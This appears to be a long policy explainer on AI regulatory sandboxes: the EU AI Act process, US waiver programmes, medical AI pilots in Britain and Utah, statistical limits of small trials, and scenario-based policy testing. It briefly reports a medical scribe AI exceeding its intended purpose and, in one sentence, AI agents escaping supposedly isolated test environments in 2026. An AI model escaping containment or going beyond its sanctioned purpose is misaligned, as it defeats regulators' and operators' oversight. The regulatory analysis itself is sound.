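The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, dates the idea to that programme. Start-ups with new payment or savings products needed a licence before they could serve any customers, and often didn't know how the FCA's rules applied to them. The sandbox let them test a product on a limited number of real customers. To join, a firm had to show that its product was new, likely to benefit consumers and ready for a live test.

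The FCA could grant a firm a licence restricted to the test, explain how its rules applied, waive one of its own rules, or promise not to take enforcement action if the firm kept to the agreed terms. It could not waive laws passed by Parliament. Later AI sandboxes have mostly used only some of these tools. The European Union offers guidance and protection from fines, while American programmes offer to relax the rules.

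### One AI system's route through the EU sandbox

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon has built an AI agent that reads job applications, ranks the candidates and drafts rejection letters. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI for selecting job applicants as high-risk, so the start-up will have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight before selling the agent. It isn't sure whether a recruiter who looks at only the top 20 of 500 applicants is overseeing the other 480 decisions.

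The start-up can take this question to a national sandbox. Under the Act's *Article 58* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), any company that meets the criteria may apply, and the authority must answer within three months. Small firms normally pay nothing. The Commission's regulation of November 2026, whose recitals appear in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), also gives small firms priority and lets authorities charge larger ones up to the actual cost. Authorities should consider how new the system is and whether the project raises a real legal difficulty, serves the public interest and would produce lessons useful to the whole sector. A familiar technology can qualify if the firm has found a new way to comply with the law. Rejected applicants can appeal.

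Once the authority accepts the project, the two sides agree on a plan. European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the draft that preceded the November regulation, lists what the plan must contain:

- the objectives, the timetable and an end date
- the legal requirements that the project will examine
- whether the system processes personal data, which would bring in the data protection authority
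- safeguards, and where necessary a procedure for reporting serious incidents
- a separate plan for any test in real-world conditions

During the project, the authority advises the start-up and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They might begin with old applications whose outcomes the start-up knows, then move to live vacancies. For a live test, Articles 60 and 61 require that applicants give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and that the start-up can reverse or disregard the agent's decisions. Article 60 limits such tests to six months, with one possible extension of the same length, but under Article 76 of the 2024 Act, an authority supervising a sandbox could allow more time. The authority can stop the test if a serious risk appears that nobody can reduce.

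Article 59 does relax the rules in one way, by letting participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose if the system serves a substantial public interest in areas such as health, transport safety or the environment. They can do so only if anonymised or synthetic data would not work, and they must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. A hospital's tool for detecting disease might qualify, but the start-up's hiring agent probably would not.

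### What the exit report is worth

At the end, the start-up can ask for written proof of what it successfully did in the sandbox. The authority also writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons, which the Commission's draft required within two months of the project's end. Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, *Article 57*, shows that the full report can become public only if both the start-up and the authority agree. Under the draft, however, authorities could publish key findings that contained nothing confidential.

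Neither document amounts to approval. A high-risk system needs a conformity assessment, the process of showing that it meets the Act's requirements, and leaving the sandbox creates no presumption that it does. Following official European technical standards does create that presumption for the requirements they cover, so it can carry more legal weight than months of supervised testing. The standards have been late, so sandboxes have a larger role for now.

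Officials who later assess the system must take the exit report "positively into account", with the aim of reasonably speeding up the assessment. How much this helps depends on the product. A maker of AI medical devices may need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks products, and a good exit report could shorten that process. Under Article 43, a company selling a hiring system carries out the assessment itself, so there is no outside assessment to speed up. For the Lisbon start-up, the report would mainly help with its paperwork and serve as evidence if an authority questioned the system later.

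### Fines and damages

Article 57(12) protects participants from fines under the AI Act if they keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. If another regulator, such as the data protection authority, also helped supervise and gave guidance, participants are protected from fines under the law that regulator enforces too.

Participants remain liable for damage to other people. Suppose the agent treats career breaks as a sign of poor commitment and rejects 40 women who had taken maternity leave. If the start-up had followed the plan, it would pay no fine under the AI Act. The women could still sue for compensation under discrimination law and win, even though a regulator had supervised the test.

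The sandbox's legal protection is worth most to large companies. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms it is whichever is lower. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €5 billion risks up to €150 million. Small firms have priority in the sandbox, but they need its legal protection least and mostly gain free advice.

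### How far the sandboxes have got

The 2024 Act required every member state to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. In April 2026, Marcelin still relied on a count from August 2025 by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. In that count, only Spain's sandbox was operating, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures cover 26 of the 27 member states. More sandboxes may have opened since. Some countries already had sandboxes for data protection or finance, but these do not meet the obligation by themselves.

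Spain created its sandbox by royal decree in 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, and began working with 12 high-risk systems in 2025. In December 2025, AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, drew on the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. Companies outside the sandbox can also use these guidelines, so the sandbox may help many more firms than took part.

The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sandbox deadline by a year, to 2 August 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. It also extended real-world testing outside a sandbox to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that, contrary to some accounts, the amendment did not postpone the whole sandbox chapter. Countries may open their sandboxes early, and the Commission encourages pilots.

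The Commission adopted its detailed rules on 10 November 2026, less than nine months before the new deadline. Until then, countries preparing a sandbox had only the Act and a draft to work from.

The amendment also delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. They were originally due on the same day as the sandboxes, but now apply from 2 December 2027, four months after the sandboxes are due. That gap is still too short for the Lisbon start-up to finish the sandbox process before the rules apply if its national sandbox opens on the last permitted day. If the start-up applies that day, and the decision takes three months, agreeing on a plan one, the test six and the exit report two, it would have its report in August 2028, eight months after the rules begin to apply.

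A competitor could avoid the wait by skipping the sandbox. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the rules begin can generally stay there without meeting them until its design changes significantly. The start-up would lose this exemption if it kept its agent off the market to finish the sandbox. AI products change often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives companies a reason to launch early instead of testing under supervision.

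### Which systems could enter the EU-level sandbox?

The July amendment also lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, run an EU-wide sandbox for the systems it supervises directly. These are mainly systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. They also include any AI system that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine, meaning one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

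There are exceptions for products with their own safety laws, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities remain responsible for these. These invented cases show which systems the exceptions cover.

| System | Whose sandbox? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A general assistant from the company that trained the model behind it | AI Office | One company made both |
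| The Lisbon hiring agent, running on another company's model | National authority | Different companies made the model and the agent |
| The same agent, after the model's developer buys the start-up | AI Office | Both companies now belong to one group |
| A model developer's own AI medical device | National authority | Product safety law covers it |
| A model developer's own safety system for a power grid | National authority | It belongs to critical infrastructure |
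| A recommendation system inside a very large social network | AI Office | The platform rule applies whoever made the model |

Two systems that do the same job can therefore go to different sandboxes because of who owns them. The sandboxes are divided in the same way as supervision, so a company would test its product with the same authority that could later investigate it.

The EU-level sandbox must give priority to small and medium-sized firms, but few of them train their own general-purpose models, so most eligible systems would come from large developers. Small firms that build on those developers' models would usually have to apply to a national sandbox. Developers could enter a system, such as a chatbot or an agent, but not a model on its own. The AI Office could still watch how a new agent behaves in a workplace before its developer releases it widely. However, the law permits this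 sandbox without requiring it or setting a date, and developers would not have to take part.

### When firms choose the most lenient sandbox

A company can apply to sandboxes outside its home country, and every member state must give participation in another's sandbox the same legal effect. Marcelin warns that companies might therefore choose the less demanding ones. Suppose one authority checks the start-up's hiring agent for bias across 20 groups of applicants, and another compares only men and women. If both projects are completed successfully, the two exit reports have the same formal weight throughout the Union. An authority that wants to attract start-ups would therefore have a reason to require less testing.

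The Commission tightened its rules on common templates between the draft and the final version. In the draft, authorities only had to take the templates into account. Under the final recitals, they should use them and may adapt them only where a project strictly requires it. This makes applications and reports easier to compare, but the people filling them in may still differ in skill and time. Countries pay for their own sandboxes, and some will have far more money than others.

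Exit reports carry little legal weight, which also limits the problem. A company gains less from a lenient sandbox if leaving it doesn't count as approval and an assessor can look at how thorough the tests were. If the EU gave exit reports more weight to attract companies, it would also give them more reason to look for a lenient sandbox.

For now, sandboxes may have more trouble attracting good applicants than turning away bad ones. Participation is voluntary, and companies have to show a regulator the weaknesses of an unfinished product. Under the Commission's draft, if enforcement officials later investigated the product, the sandbox authority would have to give them further information about it on request. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to test outside a sandbox, under Article 60, even though the company would lose the sandbox's protection from fines.

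### Supervised compliance and waivers

The EU sandbox helps a company follow the law, nearly all of which stays in force. In a waiver sandbox, the government agrees to suspend or soften some rules for a limited time. Utah and Texas run waiver sandboxes, and in September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version in the SANDBOX Act.

| | EU AI Act | Utah (2024 law) | Texas (2025 law) | SANDBOX Act (as introduced) |
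|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the company gets | Guidance, and no AI Act fines if it follows the plan | A negotiated agreement, for example time to fix violations or lower fines | No state penalties for breaking the waived rules | A waiver or modification of federal rules |
| Who decides | National authority | State AI office | State technology department | White House science office, after consulting the agencies concerned |
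| How long | As long as the project needs | 12 months, with one extension of 12 | Up to 36 months, with possible extensions | Two years, renewable up to ten in total |
| What stays in force | Nearly all requirements, and liability for damage | Whatever the agreement does not change | The state's bans on certain uses of AI | Consumers' right to seek damages |

The two designs overlap in practice. The EU waives fines and some limits on reusing data, while a Utah agreement may leave a rule in place and reduce only the penalty for breaking it. A state can waive only its own rules, so a Texas company would still have to follow federal law, as well as California law when operating in California.

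The EU has also moved towards waivers outside the AI Act. On 4 December 2026 its member states agreed on a Council recommendation that sets common principles for regulatory sandboxes in all fields. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), these sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Countries should set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable and how a product reaches the market afterwards. They should also be able to stop experiments that fail or could cause harm, and are encouraged to set up sandboxes across borders.

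The recommendation is not binding and leaves the AI Act's rules unchanged. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, nevertheless interprets the Commission's September proposal for it as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The policy is meant to encourage testing before acting, but the Commission prepared no impact assessment for the proposal, according to 1848.nl's *Fiche* (2026), a Dutch government note.

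### The argument over waivers

The best case for waivers is that some rules assume a person does the work. Suppose a state requires a licensed claims adjuster to sign every refusal of an insurance claim. In an EU-style sandbox, an insurer could test an AI agent only with an adjuster signing each refusal. The regulator would learn how the agent performs under the existing rule, but not whether the signature still protects anyone. If the state waived the rule for 500 small claims and checked every refusal afterwards, it could compare the errors with those in refusals an adjuster had signed. Without such a test, legislators would have to guess whether to keep the rule.

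Supporters can add that a waiver is temporary, so a mistaken waiver does less harm than a mistaken permanent change in the law. This resembles Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to undo. Small firms may also gain more from a waiver than from guidance, because guidance explains the rules but firms must still pay to comply with them. And a company that can't get permission may launch its product in a less regulated place, where nobody has to report what goes wrong.

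In *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 Center for American Progress report, Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner reject the federal version of the sandbox. They call the bill an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation, presented as a way to promote innovation.

Several parts of the bill, as Cruz introduced it, support the criticism that it is too broad. A company could ask for a waiver from rules made by many agencies, including those on health and consumer safety. An agency would have about 90 days to object, and if it didn't respond, it would be treated as having agreed. If it refused, the company could appeal to the White House science office, which could overrule the agency. That office advises the president on technology and has far less experience with drug safety, for example, than the agency that wrote the rule. A waiver could also last ten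 years, while a typical sandbox test lasts six months. By the end of that decade, competitors without a waiver might have left the market, and customers might depend on the product.

Cruz replies that developers in a sandbox would still have to follow the laws that apply to everyone else. Applicants would have to describe the risks and explain how they would reduce them, and participants would have to report harmful incidents. The government could withdraw a waiver. Supporters can also point out that the EU, like this bill, sometimes counts silence as consent. Under the EU's Article 60, a real-world test is approved if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, unless national law provides otherwise.

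These replies answer some of the criticism. Incident reports and damages give people some protection, but mostly after the harm, and someone wrongly refused by an AI agent may never find out why. The European comparison is also limited, because silence under Article 60 permits tests in which people have consented and decisions can be reversed, whereas under the SANDBOX Act it would help a company escape the rule that protects them.

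Most of the problems come from the bill's design, and a narrower waiver could avoid them. Texas does not waive its bans on AI designed to encourage self-harm or discriminate unlawfully. A federal programme could likewise keep basic safety rules in force, limit each waiver to a fixed number of customers and end it after a year unless the results justified more time. The agency that enforces a rule could have the final say on waiving it. Supporters of the bill would fairly object that agencies tend to defend their own rules. To address this, an agency could be required to publish its reasons for refusing a waiver, and Congress could then decide whether to change the rule.

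## What can a sandbox reveal about effects on society?

A regulator can use a sandbox trial to test whether a product works, for example whether an AI system recommends the right acne cream, and whether a rule suits the product, such as one that only a licensed clinician may prescribe. The hardest question to answer is how society would change if millions of people used the product. Sandboxes have produced useful evidence about products, some about rules and very little about effects on society.

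### Do sandboxes help firms?

Researchers have measured whether firms do better after a sandbox more carefully than they have measured effects on society. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) studied the British financial sandbox, which admitted 118 of 375 applicants in five groups between 2016 and 2019. It compared firms that had entered with firms that would enter later. This is fairer than comparing them with ordinary start-ups, because the regulator judged all of these firms good enough to admit.

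In the two years after entering the sandbox, firms raised about 15% more capital than later entrants, a difference of around $700,000. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points from an average of 6%, an increase of roughly half. If deals stayed the same size, that would increase total funding by about 50%, not 15%. The 15% comes from a statistical model of data in which firms raised nothing in most quarters, and percentages from such models can depend heavily on how they treat the zeros.

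The evidence for the direction of the effect is stronger than the evidence for its size. Firms were not already pulling ahead before they entered the sandbox, and a comparison with 158 similar firms that never entered gave almost the same result. About 75% of the sandbox firms were still operating in early 2022, compared with 60% of the similar firms. Entry was not random, so some of that gap may reflect the regulator's skill at choosing firms.

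Cornelli and colleagues think the sandbox reassured investors and made the rules easier to understand. The effect was stronger for young firms and for investors who were foreign or new to the firm. It was about half as large for firms whose chief executive had a background in law or finance.

None of this shows that the regulator foresaw anything. A lender that raised money, survived and sold harmful loans would count as a success in these figures. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to measure effects on consumers or competition. In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) looked beyond the participants and found positive spillovers, but these too are benefits to an industry. To test a sandbox as a foresight instrument, the regulator would have to record at the end of each trial how it expected people to use the product and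 who might be harmed, then check these predictions a few years later.

### Does the product work?

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Experts discuss a product in workshops, its developers test it on a computer, or hospital staff run it alongside normal care without using its output to treat anyone. Four products completed the pilot, which ended in March 2025, and seven took part in a second phase over the following year.

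One product in the pilot, SmartGuideline, bases its answers on passages it looks up in official clinical guidelines. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), it answered 436 medical questions without a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact), while a baseline model produced 23 hallucinations. This is good evidence that looking up passages reduces hallucinations on questions of this kind, but it does not show how doctors would use the answers.

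A sandbox can show where results with real users differ from those in virtual tests. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes TORTUS, a system that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. Its developer tested two safeguards. The first removed content the system had invented, and it worked in both virtual tests and real consultations. The second guarded against people manipulating the system. It worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because users were not trying to manipulate the system.

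The same report also gives a more favourable result, in which about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of going beyond the product's purpose without active guardrails, and 20% did with them. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result unless it covers more safeguards. By either figure, TORTUS often went beyond its purpose when nobody was trying to make it do so, which a test of deliberate manipulation would have missed.

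The pilot also detected a change in staff behaviour. At two hospitals, staff read chest X-rays with suggestions from AI while a monitoring system tracked how often they agreed with the AI. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow but stayed fairly stable in Leeds. Glasgow's four readers were trainees who often worked at night. The four in Leeds all worked ordinary hours, and three had more than ten years' experience. The MHRA considers the rise in Glasgow a sign of over-reliance, although the analysis was unfinished and a single reader could have caused much of the trend.

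That is the closest the Airlock has come to showing an effect on society. It shows how a few people behave once they trust a machine, but not how a profession changes when everyone in it does. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) describes the tests as "only a snapshot" of the developers' longer validation work.

### Does the rule fit?

British law regulates medical software according to its intended purpose, the use the manufacturer declares. The Airlock's workshops showed why this is difficult for AI. Numan, a weight-loss company, presented a chatbot that had a long memory, gave personal advice and could access blood results that a clinician had reviewed. Each feature seemed low-risk, but to the participants the combination looked like a medical device. An official who reviewed each new feature separately could therefore miss the point at which the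 product needed regulating.

The workshops also showed that experts apply a rule differently once they see a concrete case. Participants gave weight to disclaimers and wording when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but looked mostly at what the software did when they considered specific products. This is useful to anyone drafting guidance and would be hard to learn from a written consultation.

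Updates raised another problem, because a developer may want to improve its model every few weeks and existing guidance does not make clear when a change is large enough to require a new assessment. Participants favoured agreeing in advance which changes a developer may make and what evidence each one needs. Draft British regulations allowing such plans for some higher-risk devices appeared while the MHRA was writing its report, but the timing doesn't establish that the sandbox led to them.

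Four of the seven products in the second phase went through workshops only. Workshops can show that experts interpret a rule differently, but they can't show that a rewritten rule would protect patients better. Participants most often asked for the findings to be turned into clearer guidance.

Utah has tried to connect trials to legislation more directly. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy runs the state's waiver sandbox. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the sandbox's main purpose as finding out whether a rule should change, and how. The office lists several laws it has supported since its creation in 2024.

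| Law | What it does | Related pilot |
|---|---|---|
| H.B. 452 (2025) | Limits what mental health chatbots may do with personal information and makes them disclose what they are | ElizaChat, a mental wellness app for teenage students |
| S.B. 226 (2025) | Requires disclosure when businesses use generative AI in consumer transactions | No obvious match |
| H.B. 276 (2026) | Lets people act against intimate AI images made without their consent, and requires records of where content came from | No obvious match |
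| H.B. 408 (2026) | Lets social media users take their data to a competing service | No obvious match |

Only the chatbot law clearly corresponds to one of the pilots. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* dates the agreements with ElizaChat and a dental company, Dentacor, to 2024 and 2025, and ElizaChat's was the office's first. But the office also studies AI outside its pilots, so the order of events doesn't show whether watching students use the app shaped the law. The other three laws suggest that a small team of specialists can help legislators even without a trial.

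The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has learned more about how to run trials. Doctronic, an AI system that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions, had been live for about three months when the office published an update. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence yet of benefits. Until then a clinician had authorised every renewal, so these results describe AI and clinicians working together. The company claims that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026).

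In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged officials to suspend the pilot. The officials refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason to let the pilot continue, but also a reason not to treat its safety record as evidence about later phases, when the AI would act first and doctors would check afterwards.

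The office did change the terms. Originally the whole pilot could advance after 250 renewals, but now each group of medicines needs 250 of its own. The office also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

### What 500 acne prescriptions can show

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system from Nolla Health write new prescriptions for acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm. The system may prescribe only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. It must turn away or refer children, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

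Doctors supervise the AI less closely at each stage of the pilot. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The office's own description differs slightly, with two doctors approving each prescription at first and a monthly audit of at least 10% at the end.

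Suppose that none of the first 500 patients suffers serious harm. The true rate of harm could still be above zero, because a rare event can easily fail to occur in 500 cases. If each patient has a chance *p* of serious harm, the chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

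| Patients, none seriously harmed | 95% upper bound on the rate | Serious harms per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | about 30,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | about 6,000 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | about 600 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |

A system that causes no serious harm in 500 patients could therefore still cause about 6,000 serious harms in a million uses. By the same arithmetic, SmartGuideline's 436 answers without a hallucination are consistent with a hallucination rate of up to 0.7% on similar questions.

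The 0.6% bound is also optimistic in some ways. Doctors approve the first 100 prescriptions before patients receive them, so only 400 cases test the AI acting without prior approval, which raises the bound to 0.75%. If patients and doctors noticed only half of all serious harms, the bound from all 500 cases would double to 1.2%.

The actual risk from acne creams is probably far below 0.6%, because doctors have prescribed them for decades and know what they do. Much of the safety comes from the short list of drugs rather than the trial. A regulator testing a general-purpose assistant has no comparable list.

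An AI's harm rate also has to be compared with that of doctors, who make mistakes too. Suppose doctors seriously harm one patient in 1,000 and the AI harms two. A trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

Agreement with doctors is quicker to measure, because every case provides an observation. Nolla Health needs at least 95% agreement, and no failures of the rules for stopping or referring a patient, before its system can move to retrospective review. But agreement can rise because people have stopped checking carefully, as the X-ray readers in Glasgow showed. Utah could guard against this by having doctors record their own decision before they see the system's.

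The figure of 500 patients applies to a single product, but a regulator may want to know about a whole class. Suppose a sandbox tests 12 AI systems, the number that Spain's began with, and none fails. The same formula gives an upper bound of about 22% on the share of similar systems that would fail. If 200 of them then came onto the market, up to 44 failures would be consistent with the sandbox result. Utah's old rule for Doctronic had the same weakness, because 250 renewals across 20 groups of medicines would have meant an average of only 12 or 13 per group.

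### Why trials of general-purpose AI may mislead

These calculations assume that the trial resembles later use, but it will differ in several ways. Firms apply to sandboxes voluntarily, and regulators choose the better applicants. The AI Airlock's second phase accepted seven out of 51. Companies with careless products have little reason to invite a regulator's scrutiny, so the 12 systems in a sandbox are probably safer than the next 200. Users are selected as well, and a trial that excludes children, pregnant patients and severe cases provides little evidence about what happens when such people use the product anyway.

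People also behave differently under observation. Staff who know that a regulator will read their records have a reason to check AI output carefully. Participants at a workshop on TORTUS pointed out that users may check less as a product proves reliable. About 99% of TORTUS's output was correct by one measure, so a clinician could read many notes without finding a mistake and then miss an important one. A six-month trial may end before users start checking less.

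The product may change too. If a company builds on another firm's general-purpose model, its system may behave differently after the developer updates that model, even if the company itself changed nothing. Test results from before the update then no longer describe the system in use.

General-purpose AI also has too many uses to test. The acne system does one job, but an office assistant might do 100 kinds of task for 20 kinds of user. That makes 2,000 combinations, and a trial of 500 cases would miss most of them. Users will also find new uses after the trial ends. Testing a chatbot for drafting letters would reveal almost nothing about people who confide in it.

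Larger samples would help with all of these problems, but some effects do not exist until use is widespread. If a cheap AI service greatly increased prescriptions of the acne drug clindamycin, which is an antibiotic, resistant bacteria could spread. Reviewing the prescriptions one by one would not reveal this problem, because each may be right for the patient.

A sandbox trial can also miss effects on jobs that appear only when many firms adopt the same system. Suppose a region has 50 insurers that each hire ten juniors a year. If one tests an AI agent and hires nobody, the other 49 still have 490 openings, so most of the ten people it would have hired find work and the trial seems to do no harm. If all 50 adopt the agent and stop hiring juniors, all 500 openings disappear, so multiplying the trial's result by 50 would greatly underestimate the harm.

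Cornelli and colleagues state that their method works only if money raised by one firm does not reduce what other firms can raise. This assumption is reasonable for a few dozen start-ups in a country where venture capital investment was about £3.8 billion in 2016. The equivalent assumption about jobs holds for one insurer but not for a whole industry.

Dependence on AI can take years to appear. If trainee radiologists read every X-ray with AI from their first day, hospitals may discover only a decade later that few people can check its readings. A short trial can miss this problem because experienced staff are still there to catch the AI's mistakes, a safeguard that widespread use might erode.

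A trial can supply facts that economists need for models of the whole economy, such as how many hours an AI agent saves on each claim and whether managers use the time to handle more claims or to hire fewer people. Those facts are more reliable than guesses about what firms might do, but extrapolating from one firm to the whole economy still depends on the model.

### Would bigger, longer or linked trials help?

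Supporters of sandboxes reasonably reply that a trial can grow, and for rare injuries this is a strong answer. Utah loosens supervision in stages, and officials could raise the number of users in the same way. Each tenfold increase without a serious harm lowers the upper bound on the rate of such harm tenfold, and officials can stop before a million people are exposed.

A sandbox reveals less about social effects than about a product's performance, because a company usually advances by meeting targets for its product. Nolla Health could reach 95% agreement in every month of a trial while antibiotic resistance grew. To detect effects on jobs, a government would have to expand a trial by place as well as by number. It could let most insurers in some towns use AI agents and only a few in others, then compare town-wide junior hiring. This could reveal job losses that a single firm's trial would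 miss. But commuting between towns could blur the comparison, workers in the test towns would bear the risk, and firms that have reorganised around AI may resist going back.

Monitoring after the trial deals better with updates and fading attention. In Utah, the company must report any severe harm within 24 hours, and doctors then return to checking every prescription. Random checks can take longer to reveal a problem. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and an update causes serious errors in 1% of them. A 10% audit would examine 100 prescriptions a month and have a 37% chance of finding no errors in the first month. It would take three months to be 95% sure of finding at least one, and by then about 30 patients would have received a faulty prescription. Auditing more heavily just after each update would shorten the delay.

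Someone also has to act on what the monitoring finds. Participants in the AI Airlock pilot supported automatic dashboards but were unsure whether the hospital or the manufacturer should respond to a warning. Monitoring also covers only what it measures, so a dashboard that tracks agreement between doctors and AI will not show whether the doctors could still work without the AI.

The third proposal is to link several sandboxes and pool their results. Ten sandboxes that each followed 500 patients would cover 5,000 in total, which would lower the bound from 0.6% to 0.06% if they tested the same version of the product and counted harms the same way. Pooling should also make the participants more varied. If all 27 EU countries tested 12 systems each, for a total of 324, the upper bound on the share of systems that fail would drop from 22% to 0.9%.

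That calculation treats the systems as independent, but many products run on the same few general-purpose models. If the 324 systems used only four models between them, a hidden fault in one model could affect dozens of products. The sandboxes would then have run only four independent tests for such faults, and four clean results leave an upper bound of 53%. Linked sandboxes could reduce the problem by recording which model each product uses. An insurer in one country would then know to check for a fault that had appeared in a hospital in another.

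Even with linking, each trial needs physical and digital safeguards. AI agents got out of supposedly isolated test environments in 2026, so regulators cannot assume that a trial will stay contained.

Regulators could also learn more about dependence on AI without making trials larger. Halfway through a trial, they could take the AI away for a week and compare how well people work without it against a similar group who never had it. If claims handlers had become slower or made more mistakes, that would be an early sign of lost skill. A week without a chatbot might also show whether its users had other people to turn to. The results would come from volunteers and cover only a few months, but they would measure dependence, which accuracy scores and incident reports leave out.

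## How do foresight results enter a policy decision?

A minister who has read five scenarios, a forecast and a list of weak signals still has to decide whether to fund a retraining scheme. Officials can test the scheme against several scenarios, agree in advance on events that will start a review, attach forecasts to the scenarios, or use one instrument's findings to choose what the next one examines.

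### Stress-testing a policy

The Government Office for Science advises departments to run a plan through each of its five AI scenarios and ask where the plan fails, who would lose from it, and what they need to start, stop or change today. The office also suggests testing plans against shocks. In one example, ministers expect safety checks on AI systems to work, but nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses.

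Figures make the trade-offs in such an exercise easier to see, though it can be done without them. Suppose a labour ministry is choosing among three policies for office workers who lose their jobs to AI. *Wait* means setting up a retraining scheme only if large job losses occur. *Prepare* means passing the law and signing contracts with colleges now, but enrolling few workers until more need retraining. *Launch* means retraining large numbers from next year.

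The invented figures below are total costs in millions of pounds, including the cost of the scheme and the losses it fails to prevent. The figures in brackets are regrets, meaning how much more a policy costs than the cheapest policy in that scenario.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 50 (0) | 400 (50) | 100 (0) | 1,200 (500) | 1,600 (800) | 800 |
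| Prepare | 150 (100) | 350 (0) | 180 (80) | 800 (100) | 1,100 (300) | 300 |
| Launch | 550 (500) | 600 (250) | 520 (420) | 700 (0) | 800 (0) | 500 |

To maximise expected value, the ministry needs probabilities, which the office does not provide. Suppose it treats the five scenarios as the only possibilities and gives them, from left to right, 40%, 20%, 30%, 7% and 3%. The expected cost of waiting is then

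$$0.4(50)+0.2(400)+0.3(100)+0.07(1200)+0.03(1600)=262$$

The same sum gives 273 for Prepare and 569 for Launch, so the ministry should wait. If it wants to minimise its largest possible regret instead, it should choose Prepare, which never costs over £300 million more than the best option.

Minimising expected cost favours waiting if the last two scenarios have a combined chance of 10%, but it favours Prepare if that chance is above about 12%, and few officials could defend an estimate that precise. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem by ignoring probabilities, but it therefore gives Take-Off the same weight whether its chance is 3% or 30%.

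Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result of the regret rule. Suppose the ministry adds a tax on the use of AI, with a total cost of £300 million in Take-Off and £700 million in every other scenario. Prepare's largest regret rises to £800 million, because it would cost that much more than the tax in Take-Off. Launch's largest regret stays at £500 million and the tax's is £650 million, so Launch now ranks above Prepare, although neither policy has changed.

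Some harms are also easier to include in the table than others. Sarma and colleagues describe a common argument that governments should plan for early transformative AI because preparing too little would do more harm than preparing too much. They add that the harms of excessive caution, such as compliance costs that favour large companies and research that nobody starts, are harder to see. An official who omits these harms will underestimate the regret from acting early.

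The choice of scenarios can also affect the decision. England's Department of Health and Social Care used three of the five (Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off) and treated highly capable AI as given, reasoning that the strategic question was how the health system would use it. In the invented example, dropping the two slow scenarios and rescaling the probabilities makes Prepare cheaper than Wait, at £358 million against £405 million. Part of that advantage comes from removing Slow Burn, where early spending would mostly be wasted.

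### Searching for conditions in which a policy fails

Five scenarios cover few of the possible combinations of events. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, analysts start with a policy and search thousands of simulated futures for the ones in which it fails. According to Balzer's essay on a workshop method called the Horizon Summit, the analysts first have to specify the factors outside the government's control, the policies it can adjust, the relationships between them, and the measures of success.

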